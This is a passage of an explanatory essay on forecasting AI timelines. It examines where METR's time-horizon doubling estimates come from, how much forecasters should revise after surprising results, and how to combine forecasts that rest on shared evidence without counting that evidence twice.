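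Even below that limit, small choices in the analysis changed the estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Five public tasks in machine-learning research caused most of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In another check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record improved, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

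The estimated task lengths add further error. METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. These problems affect every analysis that uses the data.

### Where the four-month doubling time comes from

In 2026, three organisations said AI time horizons were doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave 4.2 months for software tasks. The AI Futures Project, an independent forecasting group, gave 4 and 4.5 months, and the AI developer Anthropic gave roughly four. Because these are such different kinds of organisation, their agreement looks like good corroboration.

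According to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its 4.2-month doubling time comes from a curve fitted to METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024. Adding Claude Mythos Preview shortens it to 4 months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel and Eli judged that METR's horizon was then doubling every 4 and 4.5 months, respectively, and these estimates contributed to the group's shorter timelines. A footnote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also names METR's measure. All three publications rest on METR's measurements of largely the same models.

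METR had published fits of its own, which give a much wider range.

| Source | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 50% horizons, old suite for the earliest models |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 50% horizons, new suite |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 50% horizons, new suite |
| AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 |
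| AI Futures Project | 4 and 4.5 months | 8-fold and 6.3-fold | Judgements based on METR's horizons |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 8-fold | METR's horizons |

METR's three fits also overlap, because the models since 2019 include those since 2023, which include those since 2024. The fits therefore aren't independent evidence for one another. Their doubling times can differ without contradiction, since a trend that sped up would give a shorter doubling time over a later period. If progress sped up, the fit since 2024 is the most relevant. Otherwise it is the least reliable of the three, because it uses the fewest models. METR re-estimated only 14 models on the new suite.

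AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months, about 128 days, is much closer to METR's figure since 2023 than to its figure since 2024, even though AISI's fit starts in late 2024. The AISI and METR fits differ in success rate, starting date and selection of models. METR also published its figures in January, before a March correction to a modelling mistake lowered its 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20%. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap between the estimates.

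For a forecast, the choice of period matters far more than the number of organisations that repeat a figure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. That takes 11 months at 89 days per doubling, 16 months at 131 and 24 months at 196. A forecaster should put weight on each rate according to how likely it is to continue. (All of these projections also pass well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure.)

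Some other estimates do come from separate tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its own suite of cybersecurity tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a cybersecurity study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten professional security experts, that found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Both estimates add more evidence than another citation of METR would, because errors in METR's task lengths can't have produced them. However, both use METR's general approach and many of the same models, and METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

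Tests in less similar fields would add more information. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used benchmarks from other groups and found doubling times of two to six months in science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming. Horizons for using a computer by sight were growing at similar rates, but were 40 to 100 times shorter. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. A forecaster who had looked only at programming tasks would not have discovered that exception by adding five more programming measurements.

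### A provenance checklist

Two reports count as one observation if the answers to all the questions below are the same for both. If any answer differs, the forecaster should judge how probable the second report was given the first, and count only the evidence the second adds.

- Model: did both reports test the same version? A shared name can hide a real difference. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed both of its simulated network attacks. Different names can also hide a shared base model.
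- Test items: how many questions or tasks do the tests share? Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, 155 came from the old one, some with changes, so agreement between the suites is only partly new evidence.
- Set-up: did the model have the same harness, reasoning effort, tools and token limit? AISI capped its models at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon at all.
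- Dataset: who collected the original measurements? A fresh chart or a newly fitted curve may contain no new tests. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR.
- Tester: who ran the test, and who decided which results to publish? A second team that repeats a test on the same items can catch mistakes in how the first team ran it, but not faults in the items. Gaps matter too, since METR says its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models.

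## Recognising results that call for a larger revision

A forecaster who gets used to tracing results back to shared sources can start to assume that no result is new evidence. This usually works, because most launches should barely change a forecast. But in the earlier example of a score on a fixed test, an ordinary score raised a 20% forecast to 21%, while an unexpectedly high one raised it to 33%. Someone who treats both scores as familiar evidence that scaling works, and stays at 20%, will be about right after the ordinary score but 13 points too low after the high one.

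Four kinds of result usually deserve a larger revision:

- Progress departs from the rate the forecaster predicted, in either direction.
- A model succeeds at a kind of task where informed people seriously expected it to fail.
- Developers find a new way of scaling, with its own relation between cost and performance.
- News arrives about the limits of money, data or chips.

### Departures from the predicted trend

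Forecasters have to compare results with their own predictions, because progress can be fast by historical standards and still slower than they expected. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lengthened his timelines even though METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He had thought much faster progress fairly plausible because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. If that progress had happened, the best model would by then have completed eight-hour tasks half the time, but none did.

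| AI can fully automate AI research and development | At the start of 2025 | In August 2025 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |

Greenblatt took ten points away from the years before 2029 and moved half to the next four years and half to 2033 or later. The forecast for the earlier date fell more because it depended on a very fast start. He thought models would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require task length to double every 96 days. He expected it to double every 170 days. Even after models reached that level, he thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and the rest of AI research somewhat longer. One argument for raising the 2033 forecast was that another year of steady progress made it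 less likely that AI had hit a plateau soon after GPT-4. He found this reasonable but too weak to outweigh the disappointment.

A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was overreacting to one release, since OpenAI might have wanted a small, cheap model that matched its competitors, or one that wouldn't alarm the public. In either case, GPT-5 would be a poor guide to what the company could build. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of his revision came from the year's other results and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up. His reply answers the reader's objection, but it doesn't make the year's models independent measurements of the rate of progress. He noted that the whole gain might have been a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

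Fifteen months later, a result that departed from expectations in the other direction led many people to shorten their timelines. After examining Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks, METR found that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

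The AI Futures Project was surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher, defined as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work with the best ones and no AI, would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, everyone in the group expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

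A forecaster who starts at 4% needs a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds. A ratio that large is defensible because METR had unusual access, but there are reasons to use a smaller one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing what drove the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR for much of the argument.

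One of the group's calculations keeps only the runs of its model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. METR's range for the total acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3, and unless the matching allows for that uncertainty, the calculation treats a rough estimate as a precise one. Simpler extrapolations in the same post gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

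thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought that the revisions were going in the right direction but that many of them were repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this sort of pace for months, and people who had believed them had less to revise. He also worried that some were now overreacting by taking superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Both complaints can be fair to the same person. Someone who has ignored a series of small signals has to take them all in one jump, and it is hard to judge how big that jump should be.

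### Success where people expected failure

The clearest recent case is in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

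Under the limit given earlier, a result that a forecaster thought 90% likely can multiply a claim's probability by at most 1.1, while one they thought 7% likely can multiply it by up to 14. These are maximums, and the actual size of the revision depends on why the forecaster thought the result was unlikely.

For the claim about month-long projects, the main rival is that a method is missing. Someone who believed this because models never have original ideas has lost most of their reason for believing it if the proof holds up. Someone else may have believed it because models lose track of what they are doing in long, untidy work whose quality is hard to judge. A mathematical proof gives that person little reason to change their mind, since other mathematicians or a computer can check it. The two people should therefore now give different forecasts, even though their earlier ones were the same.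 Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, but a system that can solve one such problem can probably solve many, so the later solutions add much less evidence than the first.

### A new way of scaling

Fitted scaling laws for ordinary training don't predict how much another use of compute will improve performance. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to work this out for the two newer uses, reinforcement learning during training and inference (computation when the model is used).

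Ord started from two charts that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing its scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition. Using about 100 times as much inference, by letting the model reason for longer, raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart for o3 showed a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times the inference could replace 100 times the ordinary training compute, which was roughly the increase from each early GPT model to the next. If all this is right, getting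 another improvement of that size from reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase.

Developers had still found it good value because they started with so little of it. Costs in the table are relative to ordinary training, which is set to 1.

| Cost of reinforcement learning, before and after a tenfold increase | Total cost before | Total cost after | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
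| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 to 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Every row gives about the same improvement. A chart from xAI suggested that the company had already spent equal amounts on the two kinds of training for Grok 4 by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase. After that, gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. He took this as a reason to lengthen timelines.

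The evidence for the curve is thin. Most of it comes from one developer's charts of scores in one competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. Tests of programming and science give some further support. On these, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which Ord's rule predicts if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

The inference from the curve to longer timelines has held up less well so far. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is compatible with poor returns from reinforcement learning, but it means progress could speed up even if those returns don't improve. A forecaster who learns that one input now yields less still has to consider what developers will use instead.

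A new way of scaling can therefore justify revising a forecast twice. Forecasters have reason to shorten timelines when it arrives, as Greenblatt's hopes for 2025 show, and to lengthen them once scaling it further is no longer cheap.

### Limits of money, data and chips

News about limits on AI progress often gets less attention than a record score, but it can matter more to a forecast. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a shortage in algorithms, compute or data that would seriously slow progress in the following 12 months. According to Infobae, it also said that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

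The earlier template gave a 30% chance that money, chips or data would run short before models could do month-long projects. Suppose that six of those 30 percentage points covered a shortage within the next year. Even if METR's finding ruled that out, the forecast would rise only from 20% to 21.3%, since most of the risk lay in later years. News about the later years could move it further. Experts on one forecasting panel expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. If developers cancelled half of the planned construction, a forecaster who had relied on a figure like that would have to revise the forecast substantially.

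Political limits need separate treatment because some published timelines leave them out. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. A government-ordered pause would delay the arrival of AI that can do the work, but it wouldn't be evidence against such a forecast.

### Separating evidence from changes of method

In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought forward their forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that a leading developer would value more than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons.

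| Stated reason | Kind of change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| METR had measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence | Helped to shorten the doubling time |
| They switched to METR's new test suite | New measuring instrument | Helped to shorten the doubling time |
| They cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Conclusion from data | Rests on the two reasons above and a new analysis of older data |
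| Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one | Judgement about the target | Prompted by Opus 4.6 |

The faster doubling time in the forecast came mostly from the first two reasons, so it shouldn't count as a third. Opus 4.6 also appears twice. It lengthened the measured time horizon, and it led Kokotajlo to conclude that a shorter horizon would be enough. Using it twice is legitimate if he found the model more useful than its measured horizon suggested. If it impressed him only because it could do long tasks, he counted the same fact twice.

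The two changes also differ in how much they shorten the forecast. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves 1.5 months per doubling, or 15 months over ten doublings. These figures are only a guide, because the group's full model lets growth speed up. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the post reports no change in Lifland's requirement.

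Forecasters can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a new method by first running the old method on the new data. Any change from the previous forecast comes from the evidence, and the rest of the revision comes from the method. Both can justify a revision. But if better methods explain most of a two-year shift, the shift doesn't show that AI progress sped up by nearly that much, and forecasters shouldn't expect a similar shift next quarter.

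The group's next revision came almost entirely from changes in method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI developers' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20. He assumed that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months, so it takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19.

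The dates hardly changed, but Kokotajlo was struck that the new methods and the old one gave nearly the same answer "independently", and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because all three methods use one model with the same assumptions about compute. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, although Anthropic's staff surveys pointed to about three and a half. Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the speed-up method before he chose his own settings. The post says that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

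In an earlier example, from 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and remarked that much of the change came from reflection and discussion. This is reasonable, since people don't immediately see everything their evidence implies. But another forecaster shouldn't treat the whole ten-year shift as a response to new evidence, and one who had already considered the same arguments may have had nothing to revise. Reflection can also be noisy. In comments on the April post by AI Futures Project, Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his numbers and found that he was close to Lifland on the automated coder. He admitted that his views weren't very stable.

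Cotra's original forecast also depended heavily on an assumed rate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that her main premises held up impressively but that her headline date now looks about twenty years too late. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result about every two and a half years, a 16-fold saving over a decade. A published measurement for image recognition had found a halving every 16 months, which gives about 180-fold. A reader told her in 2022 that newer data suggested a halving every year, which gives about 1,000-fold. She sensibly chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, while nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. If the faster figures were closer to the truth, though, the error from that one choice would have compounded every year.

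### Repeated underestimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters. Its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to results that AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
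| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Newer forecasts have missed in the same direction. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, which made three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the number solved by any model. The forecast was still too low, but the miss was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

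The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) makes it possible to see what rate the experts had assumed. In April and May 2026, with METR's longest 80% time horizon at 1.5 hours, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's average since 2019 and much slower than its recent fits. Before the survey had even closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A four-month doubling time would have given about 6.4 hours by December, and Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, had forecast six. The median expert also expected eight-hour tasks only in 2030, which allows three years or so for little more than one further doubling. (Medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's view.)

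Moving the starting point after a miss like this, while keeping the old rate, leaves any error in the rate uncorrected. Suppose a capability is eight doublings away, and the forecaster assumes seven months per doubling when the true figure is four. The forecaster will expect the capability in 56 months, when it is 32 months away.

| Months since the first forecast | Doublings left | Arrival, if only the level is corrected | Arrival, if the rate is corrected too |
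|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Month 56 | |
| 12 | 5 | Month 47 | Month 32 |
| 24 | 2 | Month 38 | Month 32 |

The forecaster who corrects only the level brings the date forward by nine months every year. After a while the forecaster can predict the next revision, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

Todd identified this problem in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the old trend. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low until he corrected the rate at the end of the year. The compromise was reasonable at first, but keeping it after a year of results on the faster trend would have been a mistake.

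Sometimes only the forecast's level needs correcting. A one-time jump puts every later measurement above the old forecast by about the same number of doublings, whereas a faster rate makes the gap grow. thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models could be interpreted as showing a single jump at Mythos, with little change in the rate before or after, but that the unreleased models METR added make this interpretation hard to defend. One measurement soon after a surprise can't distinguish a jump from a faster rate, but a second one some months later often can.

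Several misses can be one error, because many forecasts rest on the same assumed rate of progress. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes in the first table an average probability of 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, the separate probabilities in the table would give all four together a chance of about one in 32,000. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives a 90% chance to slow progress, under which each outcome has a 3% chance, and a 10% chance to fast progress, under which each has a 70% chance. Each outcome then has an overall probability of 9.7%, but the chance of all four is 2.4%, or about one in 42, compared with about one in 11,000 for four independent outcomes at 9.7% each. The first outcome to occur raises the probability of fast progress from 10% to 72%, and the second raises it to 98%. The other two add almost nothing. The forecaster was wrong about the rate, and should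 revise it once and use the new rate in every forecast that relied on the old one.

The timing of the scoring also makes underestimates look more common than they are. If a forecast gives the best score by December, a higher score in May shows that it was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. The Olympiad question has a similar problem, since it asked for a year and could probably be scored so soon only because the event had already happened. Todd reviewed forecasts for 2026 in October of that year, when some had already proved too low but it was too early to identify all those that were too high. He thought his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 might be too high.

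The tournament gives limited guidance on choosing a better rate. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the median of their forecasts didn't clearly beat it either, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their underestimate of AI therefore did not reflect a general tendency to underrate technology, and raising every assumed rate of progress would have made their climate forecasts worse.

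## Combining forecasts that rest on the same results

A forecaster who weighs the published results correctly can still count them twice by updating on the forecasts of colleagues who used the same results. Suppose Ruth and Hugo each start with a 20% probability that AI will handle month-long projects by the end of 2030. They read the same scaling papers, whose combined likelihood ratio is 4, and both move to 50%. Each then learns something the other doesn't know. Ruth watches an AI agent run a long software project and moves to 60%. Hugo talks to people who finance data centres and moves to 67%.

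A third person, Ines, asks them both. Ruth's evidence raised her from 20% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 6, and Hugo's raised him from 20% to 67%, a ratio of 8. Both ratios include the same factor of 4 from the papers, so Ruth's own observation contributes 1.5 and Hugo's contributes 2. If Ines also starts from 20%, the correct odds are 1/4 × 4 × 1.5 × 2, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. If she applied the full ratios of 6 and 8, she would count the papers twice and get odds of 12 to 1, or 92%.

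### Removing shared evidence

Let O be the prior odds, S the likelihood ratio of the shared results, and A and B the ratios of Ruth's and Hugo's private evidence. Then:

Ruth's odds = O × S × A

Hugo's odds = O × S × B

odds on all the evidence = O × S × A × B = (Ruth's odds × Hugo's odds) / (O × S)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For n forecasters:

combined log-odds = sum of the forecasters' log-odds − (n − 1) × shared log-odds

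The shared log-odds are the logarithm of O × S, the log-odds that someone who knew only the shared results would give the claim. Each forecaster's log-odds include this amount, so the sum includes it n times when it should include it only once. The formula is exact if the forecasters' private evidence is conditionally independent given both the claim and the shared results.

In natural logarithms, Ruth's log-odds are 0.41 and Hugo's are 0.69. Their shared forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so Ines can simply add the two to get 1.10, or 75%. With any other shared forecast, she needs to subtract its log-odds from the sum. Suppose the papers had instead justified a ratio of 2 and brought both readers to 33%. The same private evidence would then have taken Ruth to 43% and Hugo to 50%. Adding their log-odds gives 43%, which is below their average even though both had found reasons to raise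 their forecasts. Subtracting the shared −0.69 gives the right answer, 60%.

The mistake grows quickly with the number of people. If Ines asks five colleagues who know nothing but the papers, and all of them say 50%, she should say 50% too. Treating their moves from 20% as independent would take her to 99.6%. (The ceiling on what any number of scaling results can prove still applies when they arrive through people.)

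The weak point of this method is that somebody has to estimate the shared forecast. If Ines thinks the papers alone justify 40%, her combined forecast for Ruth and Hugo is 82%, but if she thinks they justify 60%, it is 67%. With five forecasters, any error in the shared log-odds is multiplied by four. Ruth and Hugo may also have started from different priors or read the papers differently, so that they have no single shared forecast. Ines would then do better to ask each of them by what factor their private evidence alone changed their odds, and multiply the odds from her own forecast by both factors.

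### Experiments on dependent reports

People double count even when they know exactly how their sources overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. In the uncorrelated condition, participants saw all four estimates. In the correlated condition, they saw A's estimate and its average with each of the other three. Both sets carry the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages.

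In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their mean, 7.75. People in the correlated condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9, and the same step recovers the other two. Someone who just averages the numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because A's high estimate is in all of them. The median guess was 8 in the uncorrelated condition and 9.1 in the correlated one. (The container held 10 items, so the mistake happened to help. Across many rounds it doesn't bias guesses up or down, but it makes them swing too far with A.)

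Participants first passed a quiz that included calculating the averages, then played ten rounds without feedback, with pay that depended on accuracy. In nine of the ten rounds, guesses in the two conditions differed significantly in the predicted direction. In the round with the largest numbers, the best guess was 38,911, and full double counting gave 25,625. The median guess was 38,886 in the uncorrelated condition and 30,277 in the correlated one. On a scale where 0 is a full correction and 1 is averaging the messages as if they were independent, the median participant scored 0.05 without correlation and 0.68 with it. The mistake cost people about €2.70 each, nearly half of typical earnings for accuracy.

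The median doesn't show how split the participants were. Most scored either near 0, meaning they saw the problem, or near 1, meaning they missed it almost entirely. Those with better school grades and reasoning scores missed it less often. The appendix to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* sorts participants into two types. Only 17% fall in the group that corrected almost fully, and the other 83% have an average score of 0.79, with a lot of noise.

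Another 94 people played for three times the money. They spent longer on the task, but the median score in the correlated condition was 0.65, about the same as before. The estimated effect of the higher stakes on the bias was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.13, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. The bias is not always near 0.68, since it was only 0.24 in a version of the experiment where participants could start whenever they felt ready.

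The bias seems to depend on whether people notice the overlap. It disappeared with two computers and one average, though this version was very easy because the average was itself the right answer. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but sent four messages based on them, the bias came back, although the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, participants switched between correlated and uncorrelated rounds and had to watch which was which, and their median score was 0.02. But the bias persisted in a market version with feedback after every round, where prices were too high when double counting made people too optimistic and too low when it made them too pessimistic.

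Noticing the overlap may still not be enough in less tidy problems. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a tumour before two doctors each reported one. One doctor was a novice who was right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior who was right 95% of the time. Sometimes the second doctor had read the first one's report.

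Participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at an average of 46 out of 100 when the second doctor had read the first report and 11 when he hadn't. But their final probabilities were almost the same, at 84% when he had read it and 87% when he hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bayes' rule gives 89% for separate reports. If the second doctor had just copied the first report, the answer would be 68% when the senior doctor reported first and 31% when the novice did. Participants weren't told how much the second doctor relied on the first report, so no single number is correct for the dependent case, but lowering the probability by only three points implies very little reliance. Participants who saw more dependence revised somewhat less after the second report, but that relationship explained only 4% of the variation.

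People allow for overlapping evidence better when the overlap is obvious. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl had 241 people rate a tennis pair's chances on a nine-point scale after hearing identical forecasts from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players, or each had watched a different one. The second forecast moved people towards certainty by an average of 0.22 points when the scouts had the same evidence and 0.38 when they had separate evidence. In a second experiment, where the scouts disagreed slightly, the averages were 0.22 and 0.36. People adjusted in the right direction, but not by much. In both experiments, the scouts' wording mattered about as much as their evidence, with two scouts who said "rather likely" moving people further than two who said "70%".

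### When the correlation is unknown

Ines may know that Ruth and Hugo's sources overlap, but not by how much. Levy and Razin (2020), in *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures*, offer a method for someone who can only put a limit on the overlap. They start from the formula for independent sources, which multiplies the forecasts and divides by the prior once for each forecast after the first. This is the subtraction formula with the prior in place of the shared forecast, and it gives Ines her 12 to 1.

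She then chooses a number a, which is at least 1, and considers only scenarios in which every possible combination of signals and outcome is between 1/a and a times as probable as it would be if the sources were independent. Levy and Razin prove that, for a yes-or-no claim, the combined odds can then be anywhere from 1/a² to a² times the odds under independence. The square appears because correlation can multiply the probability of one outcome by up to a and divide the probability of the other by up to a.

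With a = 2, Ines gets a range of 75% to 98%, and with a = 4, she gets 43% to 99.5%. She needs at least 4 in this example because the papers had a likelihood ratio of 4, which means they had at most a 25% chance of turning out as they did if the claim was false. If that chance was 25%, two people who read the same papers would both see that outcome 25% of the time, whereas independence would imply about 6%. A range of 43% to 99.5% is justified but not much use, and finding out what the two forecasters have read would narrow it far more than further mathematics would.

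The method also leaves open which number in the range to use. In one of Levy and Razin's applications, cautious investors act on the least favourable forecast in the range. That is sensible when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but someone who just wants an accurate timeline has less reason to do it.

A fixed limit becomes more misleading as the number of forecasts grows. Suppose ten colleagues have all gone from 20% to 50%. The independent answer is 262,144 to 1, and with a = 4 the bottom of the range is still above 99.99%. If all ten had read only the same papers, the correct combined forecast would be 50%. Levy and Razin show that the whole range converges on the independent answer as that answer approaches certainty, unless a grows fast enough. Analysts can therefore consider many correlation scenarios and still reach the same answer as if they had ignored correlation.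 Levy and Razin apply this result to the rating of bundled mortgages. They also quote the election forecaster Nate Silver, who calculated before the 2016 US election that assuming independent polling errors in each state would have put Hillary Clinton's chances at 99.8%.

### Averaging, extremizing or subtracting

Most people who combine forecasts use neither formula and take an average. Some then push the average towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. They usually do this by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. The table applies each method to Ruth's and Hugo's forecasts, with a multiplier of 2 for extremizing.

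| Method | Papers bring both to 50% | Papers bring both to 33% |
|---|---|---|
| The two forecasts | 60% and 67% | 43% and 50% |
| Average | 63% | 46% |
| Extremize away from 50% | 75% | 43% |
| Subtract the shared forecast | 75% | 60% |
| Treat everything since 20% as independent | 92% | 75% |

Averaging is right when the forecasters have the same evidence and differ only because their judgement is noisy, since it cancels part of the noise and there is no extra evidence to add. According to Strueder and Windschitl, three to six advisers are often enough to remove much of the random error, and simple averages frequently do as well as more elaborate methods. But when forecasters have separate evidence that points the same way, the average is too cautious. Ruth and Hugo would each have raised their forecast after learning of the other's observation, so the combined forecast should be higher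 than either of theirs.

Extremizing tries to fix this, and in the first column it works perfectly. In the second it moves the forecast the wrong way. A little algebra shows why. The subtraction formula is the same as:

combined log-odds = shared log-odds + n × (average log-odds − shared log-odds)

The correct procedure is therefore a kind of extremizing that moves the group's forecast away from the shared forecast, whereas ordinary extremizing moves it away from 50%. The two agree only when the shared forecast is 50%. On a timeline question where everyone started low and has been moving up, ordinary extremizing can push a group's 15% down to 5% even when its members' private evidence all pointed upward. Ordinary extremizing is best kept for groups whose shared evidence leaves them near 50%, or whose past forecasts show that a particular multiplier would have improved them.

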